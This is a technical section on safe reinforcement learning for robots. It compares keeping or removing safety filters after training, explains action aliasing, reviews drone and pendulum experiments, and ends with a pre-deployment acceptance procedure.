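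## What happens to violations when training ends

When training ends, the builder has to decide whether to keep any safeguard that was active while the agent learned. A safeguard here is any component that blocks or changes an unsafe choice before the robot acts on it, such as a safety layer, a barrier controller or a check on subgoals. It can be active in training, execution, both or neither.

### Four arrangements

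| Safeguard active in | Who bears the violations | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The training site, then anyone near the deployed robot | To avoid danger as far as past violations have taught it |
| Training only | Anyone near the deployed robot | To do the task with help that later disappears |
| Execution only | The training site | To do the task without interference, which it then meets for the first time |
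| Both | Nobody, as long as the safeguard works | To do the task with the safeguard's help |

The hierarchical methods fall into three of these rows. ITES belongs in the first because it has nothing that blocks an action. CoSHRL applies its cost limit only when it plans routes after training. HMARL-CBF and HMM keep their controllers on throughout. SPEIS discards its subgoal policy after training, but that policy only helps the agent explore and doesn't block actions. None of these methods removes a working safeguard when training ends, so the evidence on removing one comes from flat agents. A builder might still want to remove a safeguard, for instance because the safeguard needs a tracking system that exists only in the laboratory.

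### Why a corrected policy keeps proposing unsafe actions

The safety layer described earlier limits the corridor robot's movement towards the wall to 0.4, so proposing 0.5 earns the same reward as proposing 1. Because the goal lies beyond the wall and a faster approach earns more reward up to 0.4, the policy may well settle on large proposals. The executed actions all look safe, but if the builder removes the layer, a robot that proposes 1 carries out that movement in full, and the safety signal from the earlier example rises to 1.3, above the limit of 1.

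Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this loss of information action aliasing. Its effect depends on where the designer puts the correction. In the simpler set-up, the environment corrects the action the agent proposes, and a network called the critic learns how much reward follows each proposal. An accurate critic gives every proposal above 0.4 the same value, so the policy has no direction in which to improve.

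In the other set-up, the correction is the last step of the policy. The learning algorithm calculates how much the corrected action would change if the proposal changed slightly. Above 0.4 that change is exactly zero, so the task reward cannot move the proposal. The proposal may still move in the first set-up, because a learned critic is never perfect and its errors can leave a gradient for the policy to follow.

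Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best attainable performance is the same in both set-ups. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a safety filter need not limit the performance an agent can eventually reach. Both results apply to a policy that runs with its correction in place. A robot that always proposes 1 but moves at 0.4 because the safety layer corrects it could be optimal in this sense and still hit the wall if the layer were removed.

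The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. With a weight of 1, a proposal of 1 reduces the robot's reward by 0.36 and a proposal of 0.5 reduces it by 0.01. But the penalty shrinks near the limit. A proposal of 0.41 reduces the reward by only 0.0001, and without the layer it would take the signal to 1.005. A builder who plans to remove the layer should therefore train with a slightly stricter limit than the real one, so that small excesses stay within the real limit.

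Markgraf and colleagues compared the two set-ups on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs each. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives one fixed action for each state, treating the correction as part of the environment worked better on three of the four tasks. Several runs of the other version never converged. With an added penalty term, that version matched or outperformed the first, even when the first also had a penalty, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

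In the task most like the corridor, a point robot must find the shortest path around obstacles. With A2C, an algorithm whose policy chooses actions partly at random, every form of penalty slightly lowered the return. The best route runs close to the obstacles, so a penalty on corrections can also discourage the robot from entering space it is allowed to use.

### Switching the safeguard on and off

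*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports results for all four arrangements on a simulated quadrotor drone. A flat agent had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds while staying within limits on position, speed and tilt. The position limit was 5% tighter than the figure-eight, so an agent that followed the path exactly would break the limit. The safeguard was a predictive filter. At each step, it used a model of the drone to predict the next 20 steps and check whether the drone could still reach a safe state. If not, the filter made the smallest change to the rotor thrusts that would keep a safe state within reach.

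One group of agents trained without the filter, while the other trained with the filter, a penalty on corrections, and starting positions from which the filter could keep the drone safe. The researchers trained five agents for each setting and tested them from 100 starting points, with the filter on and off. The table shows agents with no penalty from the first group and agents with a penalty weight of 1 from the second. The highest possible return is 250.

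| Filter active in | Training steps with a violation | Violations in execution | Return in execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.8% | Yes | 222.1 |
| Training only | 0.22% | Yes | 31.2 |
| Execution only | 82.8% | None | 200.2 |
| Both | 0.22% | None | 214.1 |

Agents that trained with a filter but ran without it did by far the worst. They broke the limits and almost stopped following the path, probably because they had rarely been outside the limits during training and had not learned how to get back.

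Adding the filter only during execution prevented violations but reduced return by 22 points, because the agents kept trying to fly where the filter blocked them. Training with the filter recovered 14 of those points. It also made the flight smoother, cutting the rotor commands' rate of change from 16.4 to 7.5. The two groups differ in three ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of the filter. In separate tests of each ingredient, filtering brought training violations close to zero, and safe starting positions markedly improved the return.

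Without the filter, larger penalties led to fewer violations, but no setting eliminated them. Comparing only average returns can make the filter look unnecessary when the penalty is large. With a weight of 10, the average return was 210.7 whether the filter was on or off, but turning it off raised the spread from ±14 to ±50, and the agents still broke the limits.

Even with the filter on, 0.22% of training steps had a violation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints so that the filter always had a solution. They advise against removing the filter after training, even from agents trained with a penalty. Keeping it on requires more computing time, since a training step took 11.6 milliseconds with the filter and 2.3 without it.

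### Correction, replacement and masking

How a safeguard handles unsafe actions affects how much the policy comes to rely on the safeguard. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared three methods. Projection executes the closest safe action, as a safety layer does. Replacement executes a random safe action or one from a backup controller. Masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions. They trained flat agents to balance a pendulum and to stabilize a drone that moves in two dimensions, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each.

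All three safeguards kept violations at zero. Agents without a safeguard still had some violations even after training had converged.

On the drone task, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection, plausibly because projection gives the agent a safe action close to the one it proposed. Suppose the corridor robot can safely choose any action from −1 to 0.4, and 0.4 earns the most. Projection turns a proposal of 1 into 0.4, while a random safe action averages −0.3, so under random replacement the robot does better if it proposes 0.4 itself. Penalizing each intervention reduced the intervention rate and raised the reward for both methods, and even a constant penalty helped.

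Intervention rates only indirectly show what an agent would do without its safeguard. This is a particular concern for a masked policy, which gets no feedback about the actions that the mask excludes. If the builder removes the mask, the policy's preferences among those actions may mostly reflect its random starting values.

Krasowski and colleagues found that, in practice, small numerical errors in projection sometimes left the optimization without a solution, so the agent needed a backup action. Projection also repeatedly brings the system to the edge of what is safe, which leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. They therefore recommend replacement, unless the builder already has a barrier function or a predictive filter.

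### What zero violations in training assumes

Krasowski and colleagues' agents had no violations because the researchers supplied a model that covered all the ways the system might move, including disturbances. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) instead needs a starting policy that is strictly within every limit, and it must know the average value of each constrained quantity under that policy. With high probability, every policy it executes then meets the constraints, from the first episode onwards.

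Before each episode, the algorithm calculates a pessimistic estimate U of the cost of its new policy. If U is above the budget d, the agent runs the known safe policy instead with probability

p = (U − d) / (U − c₀)

where c₀ is the cost of the safe policy. This choice makes the expected cost, p·c₀ + (1 − p)·U, exactly equal to d.

For the corridor robot, the known safe policy could be to stand still, which involves no unsafe steps. At first nothing is known about the new policy, so U is 500, the number of unsafe steps in an episode where every step is unsafe. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps, p is 475/500 = 0.95, so the robot has a 95% chance of standing still in its first episode. Otherwise, it moves at random for 500 steps, all of which could be unsafe. The expected number of unsafe steps is therefore at most 0.05 × 500 = 25, which meets the budget.

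"Zero violation" therefore means that no executed policy exceeds its budget on average, counting the random choice between the two policies as part of the policy. A single episode may far exceed the budget. As the robot collects data, its estimate U falls. At U = 50 the robot runs the safe policy half the time, and once U is 25 or less, it no longer needs the safe policy.

The theorem also does not cover a ban on all unsafe steps, which would require a cost limit of zero. The known policy's cost must be strictly below the limit, and costs cannot be negative, so the limit must be greater than zero.

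Li and colleagues then reduce what the agent has to know in advance. If it knows a safe policy but not that policy's cost, it first repeats the policy until it can bound the cost. For a corridor robot with 100,000 training episodes and a 5% tolerance for error, their stopping rule would take about 28,600 episodes of standing still, even if every step were safe. If the agent knows no safe policy, zero violations are no longer guaranteed. The total violation then stays below a constant, and all of it occurs in an initial phase while the agent searches for a safe policy.

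All these results assume a finite number of states and actions, and the amount of data needed grows with both. The corridor robot has continuous positions and joint angles, so its builder would have to divide them into a very large number of cells. In practice, a physical robot needs a trustworthy starting policy, such as a slow, rule-based controller, to avoid all violations while it learns.

### What carries over to two levels

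None of the drone, pendulum or point-robot experiments includes an upper level that sets subgoals. Action aliasing should still affect the lower level of a hierarchical agent, because it requires only that several proposed actions lead to the same movement.

The safety layer probably affects how the upper level learns to choose subgoals as well. If the corridor robot is standing at a wall, the layer holds it in place for 20 steps whether the subgoal is one metre or three metres behind the wall. The task reward is the same in both cases, so the upper level has no reason to prefer either subgoal or to learn that both are dangerous. If the builder removes the safety layer, either subgoal could send the robot into the wall and keep it there until the next subgoal arrives.

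It is also less clear which level should be penalized for corrections. If the lower level is penalized while it still earns reward for approaching a subgoal behind a wall, it may learn to ignore such subgoals. Those subgoals then produce different movements, and the upper level's past experience becomes outdated. If only the upper level is penalized, the lower level keeps its unsafe behavior for any dangerous subgoal that still reaches it. Penalizing both levels seems sensible, but the experiments with flat agents cannot show whether it works.

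If an agent has one safeguard on its subgoals and another on its actions, and each can be on or off during training and during execution, there are 16 possible combinations, compared with four for a single safeguard. A builder doesn't need to train an agent for each one. Switching off one safeguard at a time in a trained agent would at least show which level depends on which safeguard.

### When conditions change after training

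Keeping the safeguard on after training avoids the problem of a robot depending on a safeguard it no longer has, but the safeguard may still fail in conditions that its map, sensors or model do not cover. The cost model in ITES, for example, covers only the coordinates of the maze it was trained in.

Sensor errors can also hide violations. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a safety guarantee holds only if the robot observes its state within known error bounds, so the builder has to verify the perception system too. Suppose a barrier controller should keep the robot 0.5 m from a wall, but the range sensor reads 0.1 m too far. The robot can then approach to 0.4 m while its log shows 0.5 m and no violation.

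The dynamics changed when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues moved to a physical drone. Their filter needs an upper bound on how far the drone's real movement can differ from the model's prediction. The largest error they measured was 0.127. Because there were many outliers, they instead set the bound at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations, so a guarantee based on it does not cover the outliers.

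These drones had also trained in a more realistic simulator, with noisy observations and random changes in the dynamics. When the penalty weight was 1, violations occurred in 6.3% of training steps despite the filter, compared with 0.22% in the first simulation. The task and the filter's model also differed, so noise may explain only part of the increase. In five physical flights, these agents followed the path well, with an average return of 316 out of 375. The researchers do not report how often the physical drone broke its limits.

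Some evidence comes from hierarchical agents. SHAIL had more collisions among vehicles that were not in its training data. Its safety check raised the collision-free share by about 25 percentage points both with these vehicles and with those in the training data, but did not make up for the harder traffic. HMARL-CBF also did worse in narrower lanes, although its barriers stayed on.

New subgoals are a further risk for a hierarchical agent. Suppose the corridor robot trained with subgoals at most two metres away, but in a larger building the upper level sets them five metres away. The robot has more room to accelerate and may reach a bend faster than it ever did in training. A safety layer learned from movements towards the old subgoals has no data for that speed either, so it can fail at the same moment as the robot and for the same reason.

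Deliberate interference can reduce safety more than random disturbances do. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues disturbed a trained flat agent at moments they had identified as critical. They report that its safety fell by about 72% at an attack rate of 50%. Adding a shield and a separate safe policy improved its safety significantly without retraining.

### An acceptance procedure

A builder can check for most of these problems before deployment. The steps below are written for a simulator because some are meant to cause violations.

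1. **Set the pass mark before the first test.** The 299 clean episodes that rule out a violation rate above 1% become 473 if the builder allows one violation. The builder must choose between these in advance and count every attempt. A robot with a true rate of 1% passes the 299-episode test only one time in twenty, but if the builder repeats the test up to ten times and keeps the best result, it has a 40% chance of passing.

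2. **Log proposed and executed actions separately.** Each entry should also contain the current subgoal, so that the builder can trace a run of corrections to the upper level. Positions should come from the simulator itself, or on a physical robot from an external tracking system. The robot's own sensors cannot reveal their own errors.

3. **Test with each safeguard on and off.** The trained policy should face the same maps and starting points each time. The builder should record violations as well as returns, since the drone agents had equal returns with and without the filter while only one version was safe.

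4. **Vary the conditions.** The tests should include maps that the agent has never seen, sensors with noise, delay and a constant error, and changes in weight and friction. New goals are needed too, to make the upper level set unfamiliar subgoals. It helps to increase each change until the robot fails, because this shows how much margin it has. Passing at one chosen noise level does not.

5. **Write the stopping rule for deployment.** It should state what halts the robot, what the robot does when it halts, and who may restart it.

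The results of the third step have different consequences:

| Safeguard on | Safeguard off | What the builder should do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep the safeguard as a backup |
| Safe | Unsafe | Treat the safeguard as essential, and halt the robot if it fails |
| Unsafe | Safe | Look for corrections that cause violations, such as a push away from one wall into another |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Reject the agent |

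For a robot in the second row, the stopping rule has to cover faults in the safeguard itself, such as a missed deadline or a step with no permitted action, because waiting for a collision would be too late. The correction log can give an earlier warning. Suppose that 99% of test episodes had fewer than 25 corrected steps. The builder could halt the robot after two consecutive episodes with 25 or more. If episodes are independent and conditions have not changed, any given pair has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering this rule, so a halt is a good reason to look for a new obstacle, a worn motor or a faulty sensor.

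A change to the map, the sensors or the robot's load should trigger a new acceptance test, and so should further training of either level. Retraining only the upper level does not alter the lower level's policy, but it can change which subgoals that policy receives.
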